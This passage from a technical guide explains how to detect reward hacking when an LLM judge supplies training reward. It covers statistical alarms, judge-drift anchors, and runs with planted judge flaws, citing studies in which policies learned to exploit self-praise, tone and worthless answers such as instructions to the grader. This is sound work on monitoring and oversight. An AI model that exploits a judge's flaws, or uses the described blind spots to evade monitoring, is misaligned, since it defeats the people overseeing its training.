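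1. The evaluation judge's win rate on the held-out prompts has risen since the baseline checkpoint by more than its margin of error.
2. The judge's agreement with fresh human labels has fallen since the baseline by more than chance would explain.
3. Where the judge and people disagree, the judge mostly prefers the new answer.

The training reward isn't part of the rule because it rises in nearly every run. The third condition is needed because a judge that increasingly underrates the policy also agrees less with people, and its win rate then understates the improvement.

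An early labeled checkpoint, such as step 100, is a better baseline than the starting policy. The starting policy's new answers are no better on average than its reference responses, so many comparisons between the two are close, and even people disagree on them.

### Testing the worked example

With n labels at each of two checkpoints, agreement rates A₁ and A₂, and an average rate of A, the test for a fall in agreement is

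z = (A₁ − A₂)/√(2A(1 − A)/n).

In the example, agreement fell from 78% to 66% with 200 labels per checkpoint, so z = 0.12/0.045 = 2.7. If the judge's true agreement had not changed, a fall this large would occur about 0.4% of the time. The 95% interval for the fall is 12 ± 9 points. A test with 200 labels per checkpoint would detect a true 12-point fall only about 80% of the time, and smaller samples would miss it more often.

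McNemar's test covers the third condition. It uses only the pairs where the judge and people disagree. If b is the number of pairs where only the judge prefers the new answer, and c the number where only people do, then

McNemar statistic = (b − c)²/(b + c).

When both kinds of error are equally likely, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. At step 500 it is (56 − 12)²/68, or about 28. A judge that favored the policy from the start could also produce a high value, so the team should calculate the statistic at the baseline, step 100, where it was only 0.4.

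### Signed error can grow while agreement stays flat

Signed error is the judge's win rate minus the human win rate on the same pairs:

signed error = (b − c)/n.

It is the correction from prediction-powered inference with the sign reversed. In this second invented example, it grows by 18 points without any change in agreement:

| | Step 100 | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer the new answer | 92 | 102 |
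| Only the judge prefers the new answer | 24 | 42 |
| Only people prefer the new answer | 20 | 2 |
| Both prefer the reference response | 64 | 54 |
| Raw agreement | 78% | 78% |
| Judge's win rate | 58% | 72% |
| Human win rate | 56% | 52% |
| Signed error | 2 points | 20 points |

The judge makes 44 errors at each checkpoint, but at the later one nearly all of them favor the policy. The basic alarm wouldn't go off because agreement hasn't fallen.

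Signed error is also the more sensitive measure in the original example. By step 500, the judge made 32 more errors in the policy's favor than at step 100 and 8 fewer against it. Agreement reflects only the net increase of 24 errors, while signed error reflects all 40 changes. The standard error for one checkpoint is

√{[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²]/n},

and the standard error of the change is the square root of the two squared standard errors added together. Signed error grew from 2 to 22 points, with a standard error of 5.1 points, so z = 4.0.

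High agreement can accompany a large signed error. *CogEvol* (2026), which trains models to generate pages for learning environments, reports a rank correlation of 0.75 between its reward and human ratings on 128 pages. But the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings averaged 0.25, both on scales from 0 to 1. People and judges may use a scale differently, so a gap that grows across checkpoints is more informative than a gap at one checkpoint.

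The size of the gap also depends on how ties are counted. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* reports a small test comparing a trained policy with the old one. The majority of a panel of models preferred the new policy on 63.3% of prompts and the old one on 13.3%. The majority of human annotators, who were not experts, preferred the new policy on 50.7% and the old one on 8.7%. If only wins are counted, the models' rate for the new policy is almost 13 points higher than the humans' rate. If ties count as half a win, the rates are 75% and 71%, and the signed error falls to four points.

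For comparison, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a run in which signed error hardly moved. The researchers used an answer key to calculate this error at every step, as the average reward minus the share of correct answers. When their own judge supplied the reward, the error stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 for all 100 steps. With a different judge, it stayed between −0.09 and −0.13. Both judges underrated the policy throughout, and in neither case did the error show the steady rise that would indicate exploitation.

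The alarm therefore needs a second trigger, which fires when signed error has grown significantly, even if agreement hasn't fallen and the score hasn't risen. If the judge's win rate stays at 58% while the human win rate falls from 56% to 42%, the answers have become worse but the judge's score doesn't show it. The team should also set a minimum growth, such as five points, so that differences too small to matter don't set off the alarm. Tests with planted flaws can show whether that minimum is sensible.

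### Innocent causes

Agreement may have fallen because the policy's answers are now closer in quality to the reference responses, which makes the pairs harder for both humans and the judge to compare. Human-human agreement on the same pairs would then fall too, but comparing the two kinds of agreement is an imprecise check. With 100 double-labeled pairs at each checkpoint, the change in the gap between human-human and judge-human agreement has a margin of error of about ±14 points. Double-labeling all 200 pairs reduces it only to about ±12.

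The direction of the errors is also evidence, because harder pairs should produce more errors both for and against the policy, whereas the errors in the example split 56 to 12. However, a constant bias in the judge can also make errors lopsided as pairs get harder, because it decides more verdicts when the answers are close. A judge with a slight preference for long answers, for example, may follow quality when one answer is clearly better and length when it isn't. To check for this, the team can look only at pairs on which both raters agree. If the judge's errors in the policy's favor have increased among those pairs too, close calls can't be the whole explanation.

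Kong and colleagues' rule for Netflix's judges allows for harder samples, but it has not yet been tested on a judge that drifted, because the judge in their five-week experiment passed on every metric in every weekly sample.

Different raters, or the same raters with new instructions, can also change the measured agreement. For example, Netflix's experts revise the labeling guidelines when they find a recurring problem in the weekly review. They then retune the judges to match, but a judge frozen for a training run would keep following the old guidelines. To check for a change in the raters, the team can mix 50 pairs from step 100 into the step-500 batch without telling the raters. If the judge's agreement with the new labels on those old pairs is still near 78%, the raters probably haven't changed much, although 50 pairs give a margin of ±11 points. A better but more expensive approach is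 to save the step-100 answers and have the same people label both checkpoints together.

Even with the same raters, the tests above treat every label as independent, so one unusual rater who labels a quarter of the pairs can make a chance difference look significant. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), which covers surveys where each person makes several choices, handles this by clustering the standard errors by respondent. A team with many raters can cluster by rater in the same way, while a team with only three or four should recalculate the result with each rater left out in turn.

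A change in the mix of prompts can also lower agreement. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 85% of ordinary prompts and 60% of hard ones. If 28% of the labeled prompts are hard, overall agreement is 78%. For agreement to fall to 66%, the share of hard prompts would have to reach 76%, so a small shift can't explain the drop in the example. Netflix avoids this problem by fixing the share of its weekly sample that comes from each type of outcome, and it applies the rule separately to new titles, where changes are likely to appear first.

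Labeling the same prompts at both checkpoints removes the problem and allows a paired test. Suppose the judge's verdict matches the human label only at the earlier checkpoint on 40 prompts, and only at the later one on 16. Agreement still falls by 12 points, but z is now (40 − 16)/√(40 + 16) = 3.2 instead of 2.7.

Finally, agreement and signed error can both change with the human win rate, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With the error rates from step 100 and the human win rate from step 500, agreement would be 77.6% and signed error four points. The observed figures were 66% and 22 points, so the change in the human win rate explains very little of the movement in either metric.

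### Can a fixed bias separate two curves?

*Rubric Dropout* treats divergence between its two judges' scores as a sign of reward hacking, even without human labels, because a fixed bias would only shift a judge's whole curve by a constant.

The argument extends beyond constant shifts. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity never change, its win rate is a linear function of the true win rate, with a positive slope as long as Youden's J is positive. Two such judges can give different estimates of how much the policy has improved, but their win rates always move in the same direction.

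Two judges' scores can diverge without any change in answer quality if a judge's errors depend on the answers. Suppose true quality stays at 60 points throughout a run and neither judge's scoring rule changes. The training judge adds two points for every 100 words, and the stronger judge subtracts two. As the answers grow from 300 to 800 words, the training judge's score rises from 66 to 76 and the stronger judge's score falls from 54 to 44.

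Averaging over different kinds of prompts can have the same effect. Suppose half the prompts are coding tasks, where the true win rate rises by ten points, and half are writing tasks, where it falls by ten. The training judge has a Youden's J of 0.8 on coding and 0.2 on writing, while the stronger judge has 0.2 on coding and 0.8 on writing. The training judge's overall win rate then rises by three points and the stronger judge's falls by three, although the true average hasn't changed. Plotting each kind of prompt separately would reveal this.

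Errors that depend on the answers are likely during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why reward models are prone to them. A reward model is at best the closest fit to people's preferences on the answers it was trained on. If it can't represent those preferences exactly, it will fit them less well on the answers the policy writes later, and more data from the original policy won't correct this.

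*Rubric Dropout* acknowledges this weakness and therefore also examines individual criteria. In each of the twelve runs it breaks down this way, the training judge accepted a criterion that the stronger judge rejected in 35% to 54% of cases, while the reverse happened in at most 3.1%. Diverging curves are a good reason to collect human labels early, but the alarm should depend on those labels.

### Why repeated looks inflate false alarms

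A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If a team tests at every labeled checkpoint and acts on the first significant result, each test is another chance for a false alarm.

Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* puts the false alarm rate after two tests at close to 10%, which would be right if the tests were independent. When data accumulate, successive tests share most of their data, so the rate rises more slowly. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found rates above 8% with two tests and 11% with four. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* simulated people choosing between two profiles at random and ran an ordinary test after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. About 35% of the simulations produced at least one false alarm. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that, with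 unlimited data, most ordinary tests are certain to give a false alarm eventually.

A harness usually tests for a decline fewer times, but every test uses the same baseline. If agreement at step 100 happens to be unusually high, it will seem to have declined at every later checkpoint. With five later checkpoints and a one-sided 5% test at each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 17%.

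The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. Five checkpoints with two triggers make ten tests, so each test is allowed a false alarm rate of 0.5%, which requires a z of at least 2.58. The worked example still passes, with a z of 2.7 for agreement and 4.0 for signed error. With 30 labeled checkpoints, the threshold would be 3.14, and only signed error would pass. The other conditions of the basic alarm need no correction, because requiring several conditions at once can't increase the false alarm rate.

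### Planned looks and always-valid tests

The Bonferroni correction doesn't account for the overlap between successive tests, so it is stricter than necessary. Medical researchers have long used group sequential tests, which do account for the overlap but require setting a maximum amount of data in advance. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes two classic versions. Pocock's uses the same z threshold at every test, while O'Brien and Fleming's starts with a very high threshold and lowers it as data accumulate.

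*A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, which tested chloroquine and other drugs, used Pocock thresholds for signs of harm and O'Brien-Fleming thresholds for signs of benefit. With looks at 25%, 50% and 75% of enrollment, the Pocock thresholds were about 2.37 each time, while the O'Brien-Fleming thresholds were 4.33, 2.96 and 2.36. The researchers chose Pocock for harm because they didn't want to wait for definitive proof. An overoptimization alarm is closer to a check for harm, so a constant threshold suits it better.

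Always-valid tests allow any number of looks, at any time, with no planned end. They usually pay for this freedom with a lower chance of detecting a real change. Spotify compared the methods in simulated experiments with 500 people per group, an intended false alarm rate of 5% and a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations:

| Method | False alarms, 14 looks | Detected, 14 looks | Detected, 56 looks | Detected, 500 looks |
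|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group sequential | 5% | 90% | 89% | Not practical |
| Always-valid | 1% | 72% | 74% | 76% |
| Bonferroni | 2% | 75% | 62% | 40% |

These figures are for a group sequential test with moderately strict early thresholds and an always-valid test tuned to the correct sample size. In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) obtained similar results with 20 looks. The group sequential test detected the true effect in 86.1% of trials, and an always-valid test detected it in 72.3%. Under continuous monitoring, the always-valid test did better.

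Group sequential tests lose their guarantee on false alarms if an experiment continues past its planned size. In Spotify's simulations, the false alarm rate then rose to 7% or 8%. This matters in practice because training runs are often extended. The standard thresholds also assume that each look at the results adds new data about the same quantity. Labels from step 300 and step 500 describe two different policies, so a team can't simply pool them.

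For a few labeled checkpoints, Bonferroni is therefore the sensible choice. It makes no assumption about how the tests are related, and in Spotify's comparison, it was slightly more sensitive than the always-valid test with 14 looks at the data. Group sequential tests are useful when people label one checkpoint in several batches and the team wants to stop early if the result is clear. Always-valid tests suit checks that run continuously.

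### A test that works like a bet

Sokolova and Sokolov explain always-valid tests through gambling. A gambler starts with $1 and bets repeatedly against the claim that nothing is wrong. If the claim is true, the bets are fair and the gambler has no reliable way to get rich. A fortune is therefore evidence against the claim.

In a harness, the claim could be that the judge's errors are equally likely to go either way. Before seeing each human label, the gambler stakes a fraction λ of the current money on an error in the policy's favor. The money is then multiplied by

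- 1 + λ if only the judge prefers the new answer
- 1 − λ if only people prefer the new answer
- 1 if they agree.

With λ = 0.3, the gambler who starts with $1 would have 1.3²⁴ × 0.7²⁰, or $0.43, after the 24 and 20 errors at step 100, and about $33,000 after the 56 and 12 errors at step 500.

The alarm fires when the gambler's money reaches $1/α, where α is the permitted false alarm rate, so a 5% rate sets the threshold at $20. The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes as a result about gamblers' ruin. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the initial money by 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts and however often anyone checks the balance. Dividing 1 by the gambler's highest balance so far also gives a p-value. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) introduced the term "always valid" for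 p-values that keep their guarantee no matter when the experimenter stops.

At the error rates of step 500, the balance would typically pass $20 after about 58 labels, so the team could stop well before 200. The balance grows fastest when the stake λ is (b − c)/(b + c), which is 0.65 at step 500, but the team can't know this value in advance. A high stake loses money quickly if the bias is small. The team can adjust the stake during the game as long as it bases each change only on labels it has already seen.

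If the judge had always slightly favored the policy, the gambler would eventually get rich even if nothing changed during training. To avoid this, the gambler can bet against the claim that signed error is at most some tolerated level, such as five points. Each result then counts as 0.95, −1.05 or −0.05 instead of 1, −1 or 0. With this bet, the gambler has about $1,800 at step 500 instead of $33,000, which is still far above $20.

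Carrying the balance from one checkpoint to the next can delay the alarm, because the gambler may have only a few cents left after a long period without problems. Restarting with $1 at each checkpoint avoids this, but with five checkpoints the threshold has to rise from $20 to $100.

The alarm should use only pairs with human labels. Including the judge's verdicts on unlabeled prompts could save labels, and *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) offers a method that combines a few human labels with many AI annotations. But to test for a change in overall quality, the method assumes that the relation between the true label and the AI annotation stays fixed. In a harness, that means the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay constant, which is what the alarm is supposed to test.

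### Has the judge changed or the policy?

The evaluation judge may change during a run, for example if a provider updates the model behind an API. If the judge's scores on the old answers in the anchor set shift by more than they normally vary between repeated scorings, the judge has changed. The 200 labeled pairs from step 100 can serve as anchors without further labeling.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested anchors on two collections of about 1,500 human-rated items each, one of assistant responses (HelpSteer2) and one of summaries (TL;DR). A Gemini model scored a stream of 1,200 items and, after every fifth item, also scored one drawn from a set of 200 anchors. Li used a betting test to check whether the gap between the judge's anchor scores and the human labels had changed since the start. Each scoring criterion had a separate bet for each direction of change, making ten bets for the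 assistant responses. A bet raised an alarm only if it reached $100, which kept the overall false alarm rate below 10%.

For comparison, Li ran an ordinary z-test on a rolling window of the same anchor scores, repeating it after each new score. On unchanged streams, the z-test gave a false alarm in 75% of runs on assistant responses and 67% on summaries, compared with about 3% on both for the betting test. A more careful classical method, with thresholds set on 60 unchanged streams, kept false alarms to 8% on assistant responses but caught a real version change only 8% of the time.

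That version change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through the stream, with no notice to the monitor. The new judge gave slightly higher scores, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The betting test flagged a changed judge in 60 of 60 runs on assistant responses and 50 of 60 on summaries. (Li's comparison of methods gives 97% for the assistant responses, probably because it leaves out two alarms that came before the change.) Detection depended heavily on the size of the anchor set, and with 50 anchors and one score every 20 items, the test caught the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each collection.

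Li also tested whether the monitor could attribute a fall in scores to the right cause. A second betting test watched the scores of the incoming items, and a stricter scoring prompt made those scores fall although the items were no worse. If this test raised an alarm long before the anchors did, the monitor would wrongly blame the system under evaluation. Li's solution was to wait for a set number of further items before deciding. With a wait of 50 items, the monitor blamed the system in 29 of 120 runs on assistant responses. With a wait of 300, it did so in 10. On summaries, where the stricter prompt had a larger effect, a wait of 300 items eliminated the mistake in all 120 runs. (The abstract reports 240 of 240, but the detailed results contain only 120 such runs.)

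A training harness can avoid the wait by rescoring the whole anchor set at each labeled checkpoint. For 200 pairs in both orders, this takes 400 calls, or $2.40 at the prices used earlier. The team can compare each new verdict with the original one. Suppose 18 verdicts have changed, 14 toward the new answer and 4 toward the reference response. McNemar's statistic is 5.6, so the judge now favors the new answers more than it did. Scoring the anchors twice before the run shows how many verdicts change by chance alone.

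This comparison doesn't require the human labels. They never change, so they also cancel out of the average shift that Li's test detects. We need the labels to tell whether the changed judge agrees with people more or less than the original did.

Li's detection rates may not carry over to a harness. The judges in the study scored single items, and a judge that starts scoring both answers in a pair higher by the same amount may not change any verdicts. The anchors also cover all topics together, so they are less sensitive to a judge that has changed on only one topic. If people's standards shift during a long project, the old labels stop being a good reference until someone relabels the anchors.

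### Why anchors aren't enough

Frozen anchors can't show that the policy has learned to exploit the judge's errors, because they are old answers that further training doesn't change. If the policy learns to write confident but empty summaries that the judge overrates, the judge will still score the anchors exactly as before.

Li's system cannot detect this, because it treats the judge's scores as true unless the judge's results on the anchors change. A policy that fooled an unchanged judge would raise those scores, and the monitor would report no problem because it flags only falling scores. In the worked example, the judge would still agree with people on 78% of the anchors at step 500, although its agreement on current answers had fallen to 66%.

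A harness therefore needs anchors to detect changes in the judge and fresh labels to detect new errors on the policy's current answers. The table shows how to read the two results together:

| Anchor verdicts | Fresh labels | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Agreement and signed error are stable | The judge still follows people's preferences on current answers | Repeat at the next planned look |
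| Unchanged | Signed error has grown, and raters agree with each other as before | The policy is exploiting the judge's errors | Read the pairs where only the judge prefers the new answer |
| Unchanged | Agreement has fallen for judge and raters alike, with errors in both directions | The answers are closer in quality, or the prompts are harder | Compare results on the same prompts and within strata |
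| Changed | Agreement and signed error are stable | The judge has changed, with no visible harm on current answers | Rescore all saved answers with one version of the judge |
| Changed | Agreement has fallen or signed error has grown | A changed judge, an exploited judge or both | Rescore the labeled pairs from both checkpoints with one version of the judge |

The last case needs no new human labels, because the existing ones are valid for any judge that scores the same pairs. If the original judge is still available, the team should use it to rescore the pairs from steps 100 and 500. If agreement is again 78% and 66%, the change of judge didn't cause the fall. If agreement is about 78% at both steps, the change of judge did cause it, and these labels provide no evidence that the policy exploited the original judge. If the provider has withdrawn the original, the team can rescore both sets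 of pairs with the replacement, but this shows only whether the policy's new answers mislead the replacement.

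## Testing the alarm with planted flaws

If an untested alarm stays silent, the team can't tell whether training is going well or the alarm is broken. Checks on saved answers will find most faults in the code and some unsuitable judges. To test the alarm itself, the team needs a training run with a flaw deliberately planted in the judge, so that they know when the policy began to exploit that flaw.

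### Checks on saved answers

A checkpoint compared with itself should win half the time, as in the first test of the loop on the starting policy. A stricter test gives the judge two identical copies of an answer, which should produce a tie. The team has to count the raw verdicts in this test, because the win rate will be close to 50% even if the judge is very biased. Swapping identical copies leaves the prompt unchanged, so a judge that always picks the first answer picks a different copy after the swap, and the harness records a tie.

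Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, ran the identical-copy test on 102 answers. Two Qwen judges, each with a neutral and a strict prompt, never picked a winner. After n tests without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 2.9% for n = 102. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B declared ties on all 40 pairs of ordinary answers but chose a winner in all 80 pairs of blank ones. A harness should therefore catch empty answers before they reach the judge.

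A judge that declares every pair a tie would also pass the test on identical copies. With the strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B made no errors on those copies but chose the better of two different answers only 59% of the time, compared with 82% under the neutral prompt. Most of the difference came from extra ties.

Repeated scoring should barely change the win rate, but it may change many individual verdicts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge the same 500 pairs of answers three times at temperature 0. The overall score stayed between 52.8 and 54.0 out of 100, while an average of 21% of prompts changed outcome (win, tie or loss) between runs. A shorter prompt that asked only for a verdict reduced the changes to 5.6% of outcomes. But it also raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5% and lowered the score by four points, so more stable verdicts can be less informative.

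This noise matters more for the alarm than for the win rate because the alarm compares individual verdicts with human labels. When the team scores the anchor set twice, it should also check how much agreement and signed error change. A majority vote over repeated calls reduces the noise, but slowly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two small, older judges on closely matched answers at temperature 1. On average, the majority vote needed 11 calls to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 calls.

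The judge should prefer an original answer to a deliberately degraded copy. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses five simple methods to degrade answers: cutting off the ending, shuffling the sentences, changing the numbers, removing the names, or padding the answer with repeated sentences. Padding is particularly useful because it makes the answer longer and worse. The team can degrade 100 answers, 20 with each method, and have the judge compare each one with its original.

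Current judges miss many such changes. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that grade one answer at a time. On general conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna lowered its score for 63% to 65% of degraded answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for 65% to 69%, but missed every violation of a formatting requirement. On school mathematics, Gemma 3 4B was about 90% accurate and almost always gave the same verdict when asked again, yet it detected only 9% to 10% of the degradations.

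Some apparent misses may be cases where the degraded version wasn't actually worse, since the detection rate changed by 7.5 points on average when a different model wrote the degraded versions. People should read these versions before the test. The need for review varies by task. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, accepted all the automatic rewrites for three benchmarks, but had to edit 14 of 16 long agent transcripts that were supposed to contain violations.

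### Dating the start of hacking

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with CHERRL, a training environment that adds a known bias to the reward:

reward = clean score + α · b.

The clean score is an ordinary rubric grade. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and to 0 otherwise. The main runs used α = 0.5.

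The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. Each run had one planted preference, for particular words, a friendly tone, a fixed layout or self-praise. Hacking begins at the first step where two signals are both above their thresholds:

- The reward gap is the average reward minus the average clean score. It equals α times the share of answers that earn the bonus.
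- Shortcut prevalence is the share of top-scoring answers that contain the planted feature, according to fixed text-matching rules. Top-scoring means a reward of at least 0.99, and a step needs at least 20 such answers to count.

Both signals are averages over five steps. The gap thresholds were 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, and the prevalence thresholds were 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The reference onset is the step given by most of the 12 combinations. Requiring both signals avoids dating the onset from a feature that was already common in ordinary answers or from a brief rise in the bonus.

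| Task | Planted preference | Onset | Range across thresholds | Early odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Friendly tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

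The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers over the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was more common in poor ones. Features with values below 1 generally took longer to spread, plausibly because the clean score tended to favor answers without them. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, though.

No hacking appeared in the other two settings, where the bonus rewarded a friendly tone on instructions and a fixed layout on health questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy produced these features too rarely to discover the bonus. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also reports that getting models to hack through reinforcement learning was harder than expected, in an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. A team should check that the policy has exploited a planted flaw before concluding that the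 alarm missed it.

The onset marks the spread of the feature, which may come before any visible loss of quality. On the health benchmark, the starting policy scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. The policies that learned to use particular words or a friendly tone scored 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, slightly above the starting policy. Only the policy that learned to praise itself scored below the starting policy, at 36.1. An alarm that triggers only when quality falls below its starting level would miss two of these three flaws.

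### Finding the onset from the logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the training log and looks for the onset of the exploitation. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the clean scores or the planted bonus. The agent compares early and late answers, guesses which feature the policy is exploiting, and counts that feature at several steps. It then searches more closely around the steps where the count rises.

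With Qwen3.5-plus as its model, the agent's estimates were off from the six reference onsets by 20 steps on average. The fixed-layout run accounted for 82 of the 120 steps of total error, but its estimate was within the range across thresholds. General coding agents given the same logs had total errors of 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 steps, failed to detect the hacking in three of the six runs. The specialized agent cost about five cents per run.

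The agent read the whole log after training had finished, so these errors don't measure detection delay. It placed two onsets slightly too early, and an alarm during training could do that only by firing before the hacking began. All six logs contained hacking, so the comparison gives no false alarm rate. The agent is most useful after an alarm, to narrow down when the problem began and find examples for people to read. Its explanation also needs checking, because it sometimes found roughly the right step but described the planted feature as general padding.

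### A short run with a planted flaw

The CHERRL experiments took about 2,000 hours on H100 GPUs, but a small team can copy the method with a smaller policy. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy for 300 steps in an average of 4.8 hours on a single GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory. A suitable test is:

1. Choose a harmless feature that a text search can count and that the starting policy already uses in a few percent of its answers.
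2. Add a bonus for it to the training judge's score, and log the original score separately.
3. Train a second policy with the same settings and no bonus.
4. Run the complete harness on both, without telling the raters which run is which or what the feature is.

A larger bonus can shorten the test. In the health run with particular words, raising α from 0.3 to 1.0 made prevalence reach 20% at step 80 instead of step 139. The same increase made almost no difference for the fixed layout, which was also hard to get from the policy on request.

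Planting the flaw only in the training judge tests the judge gap, but it may not test the alarm that relies on human labels. An independent evaluation judge doesn't have the planted flaw, so it may still agree with people. The team therefore needs a second test in which the evaluation judge has the flaw too. This takes no extra judge calls, because code can change the saved verdicts so that any new answer with the feature wins. If 40% of new answers have the feature and half of those would otherwise have lost, the judge's win rate and the signed error both rise by 20 points. The alarm should fire if people don't share the preference.

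### Recording delay and false alarms

For each run, the team should record the onset and the first alarm, and calculate

detection delay = step of first alarm − step of onset.

Invented results for five runs might look like this:

| Run | Onset | First alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for particular words | 116 | 200 | Detected after 84 steps |
| Bonus for a friendly tone | 180 | 100 | False alarm |
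| Bonus for self-praise | 140 | None by step 300 | Missed |
| Bonus for a fixed layout | None | None | Flaw not exploited, so no test of detection |
| No bonus | None | None | Correctly silent |

With human labels every 100 steps, an onset at step 116 can't trigger the alarm before step 200. Even a perfect alarm would have an average delay of about 50 steps, plus however long people take to label the answers. Missed onsets should be counted separately, because an average delay that leaves them out makes an insensitive alarm look fast.

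Alarms before the onset must count as false. In Li's tests of a changing judge, the uncorrected z-test fired before the change in 16 of 60 runs on assistant responses and in 10 of 60 on summaries. Counting those as detections would have made the test look faster than it was. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which monitors long conversations, also sets a deadline for detection of 33 turns after the change.

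A few clean training runs can't establish a low false alarm rate. After three runs without an alarm, the upper limit on that rate is still 63%. Shuffling existing labels gives an estimate without more training runs. The team takes 400 labeled pairs from two checkpoints of the clean run, divides them at random into an "early" and a "late" group, applies the alarm and repeats this 1,000 times. If the same prompts appear at both checkpoints, the team should instead decide at random, for each prompt, whether to swap its two results. It should choose the thresholds from these shuffled data alone and then test them on the planted runs, since adjusting them to catch a known flaw would exaggerate the alarm's sensitivity.

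For monitors that run continuously, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses the average run length to false alarm, which is how long a monitor runs on average before it raises a false alarm. For training runs of a fixed length, the share of clean runs that trigger an alarm is easier to interpret.

### Predicting which flaw the policy finds

A judge may have many flaws, but a policy can learn to exploit one only if it sometimes produces the right kind of answer and receives a reward for it. Lyu and colleagues combine these two requirements in a measure they call exposure:

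exposure = answers per step × share of the starting policy's answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts.

They tested it on mathematics problems with 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as meaningless symbols, unsupported claims of correctness and instructions to the grader. For each kind, they measured how often a judge accepted an example as the answer to 471 problems. They also sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy for each level of difficulty. These patterns appeared only 19 times in 174,760 answers from the original model, so the researchers first fine-tuned the model on data that contained them.

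The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false acceptance rate from the judge in 6 of the 12 runs, and was the one the policy produced most often in 2.

One of six follow-up runs, each with only two seeded patterns, shows why both factors matter. The policy produced the first pattern in 2.1% of its answers, and the judge accepted 61% of those. It produced the second in 0.6% of its answers, and the judge accepted 90%. At 256 answers per step, the exposures were 3.3 and 1.4 rewarded answers per step. The policy exploited the first pattern by step 60, although the judge accepted the second at a higher rate. Exposure predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in all six runs.

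All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard prompts, which the original model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited a flaw on hard prompts but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. GRPO offers an explanation. In a group of eight answers, if the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer has an advantage of

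√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

The advantage is 1.9 at q = 20%, which is typical of the hard prompts, and 0.7 at q = 64%, which is typical of the easy ones. A worthless answer that fools the judge therefore changes the policy much more when few other answers succeed. The two sets of problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In three of the four follow-up runs where the less exposed pattern had the higher acceptance rate, that pattern took over 10 to 130 steps after the first exploit. To spread, a pattern also has to be accepted more often than the policy's ordinary answers. In a separate test where the researchers blocked one pattern, the predicted replacement had an acceptance rate of 30%, barely above the 26% for all answers, and never spread.

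These results come from one small policy, integer-answer mathematics and patterns that the researchers seeded. They don't show how often such patterns would arise naturally or whether a larger policy would find an exploit nobody had listed. The lowest exposure that led to exploitation in the main runs, 1.9 rewarded answers per step, shouldn't serve as a general safety threshold.

The measure is still useful for choosing which patterns to count during training. For each known or suspected pattern, the team can measure the training judge's false acceptance rate and count how often the pattern appears in several thousand answers from the starting policy, sampled at the training temperature. For features of style, the team can reasonably replace the false acceptance rate with how often the judge scores an answer higher after someone adds the feature without improving the content, though Lyu and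 colleagues didn't test this version.

The harness should count the patterns with the highest exposure, as well as rarer ones that the judge accepts unusually often, because those may become dominant later. It should report the counts for hard prompts separately. A pattern that doesn't appear in 4,000 answers probably has a frequency below 0.075%, which limits its exposure to about 0.19 at 256 answers per step. Estimating much lower frequencies is difficult. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a method that steers the policy toward rare exploits and corrects for the steering, but the method underestimated their absolute frequency by orders of magnitude early in training.

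## When the second judge or the human raters are fooled too

The alarm compares the evaluation judge with people, so it can detect only errors that one of them makes and the other doesn't. As before, J is the judge's win rate and H the raters' win rate. If T is the win rate that careful experts with unlimited time would give, then

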